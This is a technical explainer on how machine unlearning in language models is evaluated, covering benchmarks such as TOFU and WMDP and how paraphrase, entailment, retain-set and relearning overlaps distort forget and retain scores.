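# Paraphrase, entailment and relearning leakage in machine unlearning evaluations

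## What an unlearning evaluation measures and where its data can overlap

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge while keeping everything else. A large language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, and it stores what it learns in billions of numerical weights, not in records that an engineer could find and delete. The sure way to remove the knowledge is to delete the relevant text from the training data and train again from scratch, but this usually takes too much computation. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) puts the original training of Meta's small Llama 2 model at more than 184,000 hours of processor time, compared with about one hour for the paper's own attempt at unlearning.

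Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, attribute the demand for unlearning partly to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people request the deletion of their data, but a model that has memorised the data can still repeat them. Models can also reproduce passages from copyrighted novels or help someone build a biological weapon. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most workable of these uses of unlearning, because the developer can identify the records to remove. A dangerous capability may have no single source, and a model can reconstruct it from harmless knowledge.

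An evaluator asks two groups of questions. One group covers the forget set, the facts or texts that the model should lose, so wrong answers count as success. The other covers the retain set, the facts or texts that it should keep. Both names also refer to the data that the developer trains on to carry out the unlearning. Neither score means much alone, because a model that answers every question with "I don't know" would get a perfect forget score but be useless. *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks by Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found this forget/retain structure in 82% of them. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, accounted for 31% of the papers.

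### Four unlearning methods

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model, meaning they briefly continue its training on a small dataset. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct next word a low probability.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so the model keeps drifting and soon produces gibberish on every subject, a failure that Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse.

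GradDiff (gradient difference) still raises the loss on the forget set, but also trains the model as usual on the retain set. It minimises L(retain) − L(forget), where L is the average loss on each set. Training on the retain data limits what else the model loses, so the choice of that data strongly affects what the model keeps.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a technique that trains chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. Zhang and colleagues use only the worse answers, and treat every forget answer as one. If the original model gives a forget answer probability p₀ and the current model gives it p, the loss is (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where β is a positive constant. As p approaches zero, so does the loss, so training has less effect on answers that are already unlikely, and the model collapses far more slowly.

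RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) pick a random direction and train a few layers until forget text produces large activations in that direction, which later layers process poorly. A second term in the training loss keeps the activations on retain text close to their original values.

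### Three benchmarks

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors. They fixed attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and GPT-4 wrote twenty question-and-answer pairs about each author. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the experimenter knows that the model learned about them from these pairs. The retain questions cover subjects progressively further from the unlearned authors, starting with the remaining invented authors, then real authors, then general facts about the world.

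WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that models acquired in their original training. It has four-option multiple-choice questions, 3,668 in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) and 4,157 in a preprint. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives the split as roughly 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The benchmark is called a proxy because its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues used scientific papers and GitHub documents for the unlearning, not the questions, and took their main retain score from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. With RMU, the small open model Zephyr-7B fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, where guessing yields 25%. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the model also lost introductory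 knowledge of virology and computer security, which is an example of over-forgetting, the loss of knowledge outside the target.

The Harry Potter benchmark is older and less strictly defined. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned Llama 2 towards the continuations that a model not trained on the novels might produce. They then had it complete 300 prompts, some naming the characters and others only hinting at them, and its score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007. To check what the model retained, they used standard tests of language and common sense, including HellaSwag, where its score fell from 0.577 to 0.557. Some knowledge of the books remained, since the model's answer included Hogwarts when they asked for famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich warned that testing by prompts could miss knowledge that a more adversarial method would extract.

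Researchers still use these datasets. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language models. In September 2026, *Cascade* (2026) reported results on TOFU, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reported results on WMDP.

### Suppression, removal and the retain-only model

A low forget score shows that the model did not give the answer, but not why. The knowledge may have been removed from the weights, or it may have been suppressed, so that it is still in the weights but hard to express.

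Nikolai Abilov, one of TOFU's invented people, was born in Astana, Kazakhstan. If unlearning only suppresses this fact, the model still links Abilov to Astana but has learned to refuse or name another city. A differently worded prompt or a little more training may then recover the birthplace. If unlearning removes the fact, there is nothing to recover, because the weights would look no different if GPT-4 had made Lima his birthplace. This is the mutual-information definition of removal, in plain words, from Deeb and Roger (2024), *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that current methods for language models mostly suppress information.

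How much this matters depends on what access people have to the model. Thorough suppression may be enough if users can only type questions into a company's website. It protects much less if outsiders can fine-tune the model, because the developer has published the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service. Researchers simulate this with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model on some data and then ask about the removed facts again. If the model can answer again and the data did not supply the answers, the weights must still have contained them after unlearning.

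An evaluator also needs to know how a model behaves when it has never been trained on the forget set. The reference is a retain-only model, which has had the same training without that data. TOFU makes one practical to train because its invented authors are introduced in a short round of fine-tuning, which the experimenter can repeat without some of them. A retain-only model still generates answers to questions about the missing data. When Thaker and colleagues asked theirs who was born in Astana on Abilov's birthday, in a prompt that also contained a question about a retained author, it produced a fluent sentence about historical fiction that named nobody.

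Maini and colleagues therefore compare distributions of probability ratios. For each forget question, they divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the retain-only model, and its p-value is the "forget quality". A value below 0.05 means that the test can distinguish the two models. None of the four methods tested reached 0.05 when the task was to forget two authors. Some did on larger forget sets, but the resulting models were unusable for anything else.

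Comparison with a retain-only model is impractical for WMDP because producing one would require repeating the original training. Evaluators instead compare the unlearned model's accuracy with chance, which is 25% on four-option questions. Accuracy should fall to about that level but not far below it, since a model that scores far below chance over many questions is probably avoiding correct answers it still retains.

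### Four overlaps

All these comparisons assume that the groups of data are separate. Held-out questions, meaning test questions not used in the unlearning, should test something that the unlearning did not train on. Neither the retain data nor the data for a relearning test should contain the target. This assumption can fail in four places.

| Overlap | What coincides | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
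| Paraphrase leakage | Held-out questions only reword questions used in the unlearning | Forgetting looks more general than it is |
| Entailment leakage | The removed fact follows from facts that the model keeps | The fact looks gone but stays within reach |
| Retain-set leakage | Retain data state, imply or depend on the removed fact | The goal contradicts itself, and a fall in the retain score may be damage or success |
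| Answers in the relearning data | Fine-tuning data contain the answers to the test questions | Removed knowledge looks merely hidden |

Each of these problems can arise with Nikolai Abilov's birthplace. One TOFU question asks for the author born in Astana on 7 February 1952. Suppose a developer unlearns on that question and then tests with "Name the writer whose birth took place in Astana on 7 February 1952". This rewords the same request, so a model that has learned to fail on this combination of city and date will pass. The test doesn't ask where Abilov was born, and the model may well still be able to answer that. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) use the term "under-forgetting" for cases where other questions still bring out removed facts.

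Common practice makes this mistake easy. Thaker and colleagues point out that TOFU tests unlearning on its own training questions and on variations of them. *SAUL* (2026) soundly kept its reworded TOFU questions out of the unlearning, but it instructed the paraphrasing model to keep exactly the same meaning and the same type of question. Failing such a test is informative, but passing it shows only that the forgetting survives a change of wording. *Cascade* tests more broadly, with some prompts that bring up the person without directly requesting the fact and others that give a partial clue.

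If the developer removes only the birthplace and leaves the rest of the biography in place, two of the remaining statements might be that Abilov never lived outside the city of his birth before he turned twenty, and that he went to school in Astana. The model fails the direct question and gets an excellent forget score, but the answer is easy to infer from those two statements. The unlearning method may have worked perfectly, but the forget set was too small. Comparing against a retain-only model doesn't reveal this, because that model has learned the same two statements and can make the same deduction. TOFU reduces the problem by removing all twenty questions about an author together. Hazardous knowledge has no such clear boundary, and Barez and colleagues give the example of a chemical synthesis route that a model may reconstruct from the benign chemistry it retains.

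Retain data can also contain the birthplace. For example, a retained author's biography might mention that she was born in Astana, like her friend Nikolai Abilov. GradDiff's forget term would then raise the loss on that fact while its retain term lowered it, and the outcome would depend on which effect was stronger. If the same sentence were turned into a retain question about Abilov's birthplace, a model that had properly forgotten him would get a lower retain score. Thaker and colleagues make the general point that effective unlearning *should* lower the retain score wherever retain questions correlate with the forget data. Li and colleagues encountered a related problem during training. They had collected retain texts on biology and computing, but RMU performed better with general Wikipedia text, whose content was distinct enough not to reteach the model what it had unlearned.

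In a relearning test, overlap can cause the opposite error by making successful unlearning look like a failure. Suppose unlearning has removed Nikolai Abilov's birthplace, Astana, from a model's weights. An evaluator then fine-tunes the model on a survey of Kazakh writers that mentions "Astana-born Nikolai Abilov", asks for his birthplace, and gets the right answer. The evaluator concludes that the knowledge was only suppressed, but the model learned the answer from the survey. Hu and colleagues use "relearning" only when the fine-tuning data are insufficient to supply the answers, and regard the other cases as plain learning. They cite an earlier experiment that fine-tuned on the first three Harry Potter books, which directly answer some of the test prompts, such as one about who Harry's friends are.

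Overlapping questions in a dataset can make forgetting look greater or smaller than it is. Deeb and Roger found that WMDP includes questions that draw on the same information. A developer who unlearns on one such question and tests on its near-duplicate will overestimate the forgetting. An evaluator who fine-tunes on one and tests on the other will underestimate it. To avoid this second error, Deeb and Roger filtered the benchmark before splitting it for a relearning test.

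## Checking whether held-out questions only reword the training questions

Rewording a question is a fair minimum test of whether a model has lost a fact, and unlearned models sometimes fail it. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions in 25 ways and measured how probable the correct answer remained after unlearning. Paraphrases that changed a modal verb, such as "can" or "could", left the answer most accessible in all three model families. In one example, an author's full name still had a probability of 0.83 when the prompt began with "Tell me", but 0.62 when it was a question with the birthplace and birth date swapped. In another example, after unlearning on Hindi questions written in Latin letters, the probability of one answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Hindi's own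 script.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because a reworded question is almost the same training example as the original. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword the test questions of GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and trained Llama 2 13B on the rewordings. Its score on the original questions rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. Unlearning is also a form of training, so its effects should carry over between wordings similarly.

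### Asking for the same fact by another route

A stronger test is to ask for the same fact in a way that was not used in the unlearning training. Peleg and colleagues built SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events) to do this. It uses real facts that models learned in their original training. The four topics are the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to extract 25 facts, which they checked with ChatGPT and by hand.

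One of these facts is that Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. SUITE has three types of question about it:

- A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact: how many seconds after liftoff did Challenger break apart?
- A reverse question supplies the fact and asks for the topic: which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?
- An indirect question asks for the fact but only describes the topic, for instance as "the disaster of January 1986".

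To answer the indirect question, the model must identify the disaster and then recall the number. It cannot deduce the number from other facts it has kept, which would be a different kind of leak.

Each question has 15 variants, made up of ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the variants for training and Gemini 3 Pro wrote those for testing, so a method could not succeed by adapting to one model's style. The training data contain direct and reverse questions, while indirect questions appear only in the test. A fact counts as forgotten only if no variant reveals it. The evaluator also repeats the questions with three retain questions in front, which encourages the model to answer.

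### What a paraphrase-only test missed

Peleg and colleagues compared SUITE with LKF*, a test that uses only paraphrases. They modelled LKF* on a dataset of lesser-known historical facts that Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts*. In that dataset's section on the Challenger disaster, 18 of the 20 forget questions name the shuttle. LKF* uses 16 wordings of each of SUITE's 25 direct questions for training, and new wordings of the same questions for testing.

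The researchers then used all three types of SUITE question to test the models trained on LKF*. The table gives the percentage of facts that each model still revealed. Its last column shows the results of training on SUITE instead.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any type | Any type, trained on SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
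| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 12 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 92 | 36 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

PDU (primal-dual unlearning) treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn, from Singh and colleagues, trains the model to reply "No idea", and JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' revision of it.

Every method appears to work on direct questions. After RMU, the model reveals only 4% of the facts on direct questions, but 80% when indirect questions are also counted and 100% on reverse questions. NPO and PDU do better than RMU on indirect questions, but the model still reveals 92% of the facts on reverse questions. After GradDiff, JensUn or JensUn++, the model reveals at most 16% in all these tests, although GradDiff also cuts its accuracy on retained knowledge by about half.

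RMU probably failed because the model learned to react to the name "Challenger". Peleg and colleagues found that the model trained on LKF* produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained "Challenger" with a capital letter, but not when it contained "challenger". Paraphrases of a direct question keep the name, but indirect and reverse questions leave it out.

Every reverse question about this topic leads back to Challenger, and there were only a few space shuttles to choose from. A model could therefore have lost the figure of 73 seconds and still answer correctly if it retains the fact that Challenger broke apart. A reverse score of 92% shows that the topic remains accessible, but not that 92% of the individual details do. Indirect questions are better evidence about the details because the model has to supply them.

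These results cover one topic and one small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. In the last column, the models were trained on SUITE's data, which include reverse questions, so the reverse questions in the test are only paraphrases too. That leaves indirect questions as the only unfamiliar type. They add 60 percentage points to RMU's score on direct questions, 8 to PDU's, 4 to NPO's and nothing to the others. The researchers could also see these forget scores while tuning each method on this topic, which favours low scores.

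Tuning did not make RMU effective. Its score over all question types stayed at 96% or higher in every setting tested except one. In that setting the score fell to 76%, but the model's accuracy on MMLU also fell to 23.5%, no better than guessing.

Peleg and colleagues later removed all four topics from the same model one after another, using the five other methods. On average, JensUn++ left 3% of the facts, JensUn 14%, NPO 29%, PDU 33% and GradDiff 38%. Prompts in French and Spanish, role-playing and other ways around a model's refusals exposed at most 2% more of the facts, so asking by another route had been the harder test. Many of the low scores came with unusable output. JensUn answered 77% of forget questions with gibberish, and GradDiff 84%.

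### Counting facts instead of wordings

JensUn's 12% leak rate in the table is three facts out of 25. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting every score with a standard error, which estimates how much the score would typically vary if the evaluator had drawn different questions. When each result is either a leak or not, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the leak rate and n is the number of independent results. For JensUn, this is √(0.12 × 0.88/25) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

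Fifteen variants of each question make 375 questions. An evaluator who treated them as independent would put n = 375 into the formula and get 1.7 points. The score would look almost four times as precise, although the evaluator had tested no additional facts. SUITE avoids this mistake by recording one result per fact. The mistake arises when an evaluator averages over all the answers. A leak rate of 12% would then mean 45 leaking answers, which could come from three facts that leak under every wording or from all 25 facts leaking occasionally.

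Results for different wordings of the same question often agree, but not always, so the right figure lies between these extremes. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values of language models, gives a correction from survey research called the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1). Here m is the number of variants per fact, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same fact. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For the 375 questions, the effective sample size is 25 if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, it is about 47, and the standard error is 4.7 points.

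Miller gives a formula for a clustered standard error, which estimates this dependence from the results. His closest real example is MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but grouping each problem's translations raised it to 1.62.

Twenty-five facts are also too few for the usual confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For the 12% leak rate, it would run from about −1% to 25%, which includes impossible negative values. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using such intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from 4% to 30%.

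A perfect score also leaves considerable uncertainty. If the true leak rate were 11%, a sample of 25 independent facts would still show no leaks about one time in twenty. This matters when the 25 facts are a sample from a larger body of knowledge, but not when they are all that the developer needs to remove.

### Scoring the meaning of an answer

Each of these results depends on how the evaluation judges whether an answer reveals the fact. TOFU and several other benchmarks use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If the reference answer is "Nikolai Abilov was born in Astana, Kazakhstan", the wrong answer "Nikolai Abilov was born in Lima, Peru" matches five of the seven words in the reference. "The Kazakh capital" matches none of them, but reveals the birthplace.

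Singh and colleagues replaced ROUGE-L with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they used to judge whether a model's answer is correct, given the question and the reference answer. On 360 queries, Gemini's judgments agreed closely with those of human raters, while ROUGE-L agreed poorly. Switching to Gemini also changed the ranking of unlearning methods on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used a smaller model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. They counted an answer as a leak if it and the reference answer implied each other, even when the wording differed. This smaller model works across languages, so they could also test translations. After another model learned TOFU's facts in German and then unlearned them in English, its score on the German forget questions fell from 90 to 49,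 and a test in English alone would have missed the knowledge that remained.

### Taking the worst answer over many wordings

Averaging over rewordings can hide a leak that only a few of them reveal. *Cascade*, for example, takes the unweighted mean over its five forms of question, so four forms that reveal nothing can offset one that does. Singh and colleagues use worst-case scoring instead. They write 15 paraphrases of each forget question, ask each one both alone and after three retained question-and-answer pairs, and count the fact as forgotten only if every answer is wrong. On their own dataset, this raised the measured share of surviving facts by up to 43% over asking a single question.

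They still average over wordings on the retain set to measure the model's usual performance. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) took the same approach to forgetting in their tests on TOFU and RWKU.

Worst-case scoring gives a model more chances to be right, including by luck. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the original model's score also rose, by 31%, so an unlearned model's score means little without the original's score under the same procedure. Questions with few possible answers are unsuitable. Many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers, and a model that guesses 15 times will almost certainly be right at least once. Singh and colleagues therefore chose questions whose answers are specific names, dates or places.

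The judge's errors accumulate in the same way. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a leak in 1% of harmless answers, and the evaluator collects 45 answers per fact. If the errors are independent, about 36% of forgotten facts will appear to have leaked. The scores of 0% on SUITE suggest that its judge rarely made this mistake, but an evaluator with a weaker judge should read the answers behind each reported leak.

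Strict scoring also cannot compensate for a narrow set of questions. In Singh and colleagues' test, RMU reduced the share of facts the model revealed from 76% to 12%, even when they took the worst answer across all paraphrases. The drop is large, but their questions came from the dataset that LKF* imitates and included no systematic set of reverse or indirect questions.

### Sampling several answers to one question

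Most evaluators also collect only one answer per prompt, using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word or word fragment. Deployed chatbots usually pick at random among the likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. An unlearned model may give a harmless answer most of the time but occasionally state the removed fact. Once it produces the first part of the fact, the rest often becomes very probable.

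Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, proposed a measure of this risk. An evaluator samples k answers to a question, gives each a leakage score S between 0 and 1, and keeps the highest:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

E denotes the average over repeated draws. If the judge only decides whether each answer leaks, leak@k is the probability that at least one of k answers leaks.

Sampling exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate, so the researchers sample a larger number, n, and average over every possible group of k. If c of the n answers leak, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 4 of 200 answers leak. A single answer then leaks 2% of the time, but leak@64 is about 79%.

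Reisizadeh and colleagues applied the measure to TOFU, WMDP and MUSE-News, a benchmark made from news articles. Leakage rose sharply with k for almost all existing methods, but the methods ranked in largely the same order as under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding may therefore be good enough for choosing between methods, but it is a poor basis for claiming that unlearning has removed a fact.

Repeated sampling also needs a comparison with a retain-only model. The answer to one MUSE-News question is 669, the new number of bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. Three unlearned models and a retain-only model, which was retrained without the articles, all failed to give this number with greedy decoding, but each gave it in at least one of 64 sampled answers. The retain-only model's correct answer was presumably a lucky guess. An evaluator should calculate leak@k for the unlearned and retain-only models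 with the same k and sampling settings, and treat only the difference as evidence of surviving knowledge.

### Finding near-duplicates between two question sets

An evaluator who did not write both question sets must search them for rewordings. The usual methods look for long runs of shared words or characters, which paraphrasing easily breaks up. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of programming problems with the same content but different wording. They applied the filters that AI developers described in reports on their own models, along with other standard methods. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs.

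Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, work better. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts are alike. But no similarity threshold cleanly separates duplicates from other questions on the same subject. Spiesberger and colleagues sampled pairs with a similarity above 0.8 and found that between 60% and 85% were real duplicates. Yang and colleagues had already proposed using embeddings only to find candidate pairs, then asking a language model to judge each one. The following procedure adapts their method to unlearning.

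1. For each question, record the fact it tests, the information it supplies and the answer it requests. If both sets come from one list of facts, keep the fact's number attached to every question.

2. Choose the pairs to compare. With a few hundred questions in each set, a language model can check every pair. For larger sets, embed each question with its answer and retrieve many neighbours. In one collection that Spiesberger and colleagues examined, only 28% of the problems had a duplicate as their closest match, but 76% had one among the closest 100 in each training dataset. If the sets contain translations, use an embedding model trained on several languages.

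3. Have a language model label each pair as a rewording, the same fact by another route, or different facts. A rewording supplies the same information and requests the same answer. Reverse and indirect questions take another route. For multiple-choice questions, compare the question text separately from the options, because Yang and colleagues found that shared options such as "True, False" can make unrelated questions look like copies.

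4. Check a sample by hand at every level of similarity, including pairs that the model labelled as different. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked 190 items, their judge had recognised at least 96% of the equivalent pairs, but had missed up to 30% of those where one problem covered only part of the other. If the sample reveals many misses, revise the instructions and run the labelling again.

5. Decide which pairs to exclude according to what the test should show. To test whether forgetting extends to other ways of asking, report rewordings separately and base the result on questions that take another route. To test whether it extends to facts outside the unlearning data, exclude both types and preferably add questions from another source. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on rewordings of half of a reasoning benchmark, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on the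 other half too. Questions from one benchmark can evidently share learnable patterns even when they are not duplicates.

6. Group the remaining questions by fact, and report the number of groups alongside the number of questions. Calculate the standard error from the groups.

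## Checking whether a removed fact follows from facts the model keeps

A model can fail every question about a removed fact, however worded, and still retain other facts that together imply the answer. More rewordings will not expose this, and indirect questions like those in SUITE will not either, because answering them requires the removed fact itself. The evaluator has to test which other facts the model retains.

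### Superficial and deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define the problem using a knowledge base K, which holds the facts the model knows before unlearning, and a set of rules R for deducing new facts from old ones. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, so (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) means that Camila's child is Wyatt. Applying the rules to K until they produce nothing new gives the deductive closure, Ω(K, R), which contains the facts in K and everything that follows from them under R.

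Suppose a developer wants to remove a target fact k, and the unlearning method removes a set of facts U. The model then keeps K ∖ U, the facts in K that are not in U.

- Unlearning is superficial if the model loses k itself but k is still in Ω(K ∖ U, R).
- It is deep if k is not in Ω(K ∖ U, R).
- It is minimal deep unlearning if every fact in U also had to go, so that restoring any one of them would make k deducible again.

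In Wu and colleagues' example, the target fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also stores the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, that Camila's husband is Xavier, and that Xavier's wife is Camila. The target follows from the husband and father facts by the rule that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y.

Suppose R also contains the rule that if Xavier's wife is Camila, then Camila's husband is Xavier. The possible deletions are then as follows.

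| Facts removed | What the remaining facts imply | Kind of unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Husband and father give the child | Superficial |
| Child, husband | Wife gives husband, which with father gives the child | Superficial |
| Child, father | Nothing about Camila's child | Minimal deep |
| Child, husband, wife | Nothing about Camila's child | Minimal deep |
| Child, father, wife | Nothing about Camila's child | Deep, but the wife fact could have stayed |

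The smallest sufficient deletion is the child and father facts. Removing the child, husband and wife facts is also minimal, even though it removes one more fact, because none of the three can be kept. Larger families provide more ways to deduce a fact. If Wyatt had a sister and the model retained the fact that her mother was Camila, it could deduce that Wyatt was Camila's child without any facts about Xavier. In Wu and colleagues' dataset, deeply unlearning a single fact can require removing more than ten.

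The result is reliable only if the rules are correct. The husband-and-father rule gives a false answer if Wyatt is Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. Two of the ten rules that Wu and colleagues list for deducing a child are worse, since they count a son's wife or a daughter's husband as another child. A bad rule can lead an evaluator to demand the removal of facts that don't imply the target.

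### Measuring how much of the support has gone

Wu and colleagues call their main metric recall, in the statistical sense. "Coverage" is a clearer name here, because recall also means remembering a fact. For each minimal set U*, the evaluator calculates the share of its facts that the method removed, then takes the highest share:

coverage = max |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

A second metric, accuracy, is the share of all facts outside that best-covered set that the model still knows.

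If unlearning removes the child and husband facts, it has removed one of the two facts in the sufficient deletion {child, father} and two of the three in {child, husband, wife}, so coverage is 67%. Accuracy is 100%, because the model has kept the father fact, which is the only one outside the better-covered set. The target is still deducible, as it is whenever coverage is below 100%, because the method has not completed any sufficient deletion. A pass mark of 80% is therefore lenient, since a method can reach it while the target remains deducible.

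Finding the best-covered set exactly can take too much computation, so Wu and colleagues generate minimal sets by a randomised search. They found between 6 and 17 such sets for more than half of their facts. Because the search can miss the best-covered set, the measured coverage may be slightly too low.

The EDU-RELAT dataset has 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules. The models fine-tuned on it were GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Four methods were then used to try to unlearn 55 facts, one at a time: gradient ascent, NPO, an adaptation of Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method, and task vectors, which subtract the weight changes produced by extra training on the target.

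No method reached 80% on both accuracy and coverage for any model. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B had the best averages, with 75% coverage when accuracy was at least 80%, and 77% accuracy when coverage was at least 80%. The Harry Potter method kept at most 21% accuracy when coverage was at least 80%.

Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage, so the damage came from also removing the facts that imply it. Facts closely related to the target were also damaged more. At 80% coverage on the two Llama models, gradient ascent left more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. A retain score averaged over both would understate the loss of family relationships.

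### Real-world facts rarely have exact rules

In real-world data, unlike in an invented family, one fact often makes another likely without proving it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead of fixed rules to judge how strongly a set of facts supports the target. They took their facts from YAGO3-10, a database with over a million entries drawn largely from Wikipedia, and chose 200 targets that each model already knew.

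For each target, they explored outwards from its subject. They took candidate facts from the database and asked the unlearned model whether each was true, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". A fact counted as retained if the model chose "Yes" and the entropy of its answer was at most 1:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the adjusted probability of each option. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it is split evenly between two options. The search then moved on to the object of each retained fact, up to three steps from the start. Finally, OpenAI's o4-mini rated from 0 to 5 how well the retained facts supported the target, with instructions to rely only on those facts.

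The effectiveness score is the average proportional fall in that rating after unlearning. Wei and colleagues calculated it twice, first from the model's confidence in the target alone and then from all the retained facts. Counting the related facts lowered the score by at least 20% in most settings. With NPO on Llama 3 8B, it fell from 0.690 to 0.585 in one setting and from 0.181 to 0.010 in another.

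Some of the large percentage drops come from methods that had hardly worked. One score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. A small drop can also be misleading. For SCRUB, a method that trains the model to imitate its original self on retained data, the score on Qwen 2.5 7B fell only from 0.963 to 0.941. But that model had also changed its answers to 39% of the nearby facts it should have kept, so it had fewer facts from which to infer the removed one.

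The ratings also mix deduction with educated guessing. In one example, the target was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The judge could still infer it, partly from the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. These facts make the target plausible, but who owns a building doesn't determine who designed it. Family rules give a definite answer, but here the evaluator must decide how plausible a target must be to count as leaked.

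Wei and colleagues checked the judge on 50 targets and found no case where it had used outside knowledge. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. When the judge rated a target as more inferable than the students did, the students often had 50 to 100 facts to read and had probably missed a way to derive the target. When it rated a target as less inferable, it had typically missed a step.

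### Unlearning the neighbouring facts as well

If the forget set is too small, a developer can try to enlarge it automatically. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) introduces GraphSU, which builds a graph linking training examples that share names, relations or values, have similar meanings, or would push the model's outputs in similar directions during training. The method spreads a score along these links from the examples to forget, then applies a weaker version of the unlearning to the highest-scoring neighbours.

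The evaluation used templates to query the target directly, by paraphrase, through an alias, through a related fact and in several other ways. On TOFU with GPT-2 Medium, unlearning only the requested examples left 93.3% of the probes leaking. Unlearning the neighbours as well reduced this to 46.8%.

The templates used the same extracted facts as the graph, and some also used examples linked in it. Khan and colleagues therefore had another model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, write 736 new probes using only the original questions and answers, without the graph or the templates. They also added new ways of detecting a leak.

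| Probes | Leak detector | Requested examples only | With neighbours | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Original | 93.3% | 46.8% | 46.4 points |
| Independent | Comparison with the original model | 74.2% | 61.7% | 12.5 points |
| Independent | Several detectors combined | 75.7% | 62.1% | 13.6 points |
| Independent | Original | 96.2% | 93.5% | 2.7 points |

The rows that use the original detector differ only in their probes, and the improvement almost disappears in that comparison. That detector flagged nearly everything in the independent test, so it had little room to show a difference. The other detectors suggest a real benefit, but a much smaller one than the templates suggested. These results all come from a single training run. Many of the probes also test rewording and aliases, so the results only partly measure deduction.

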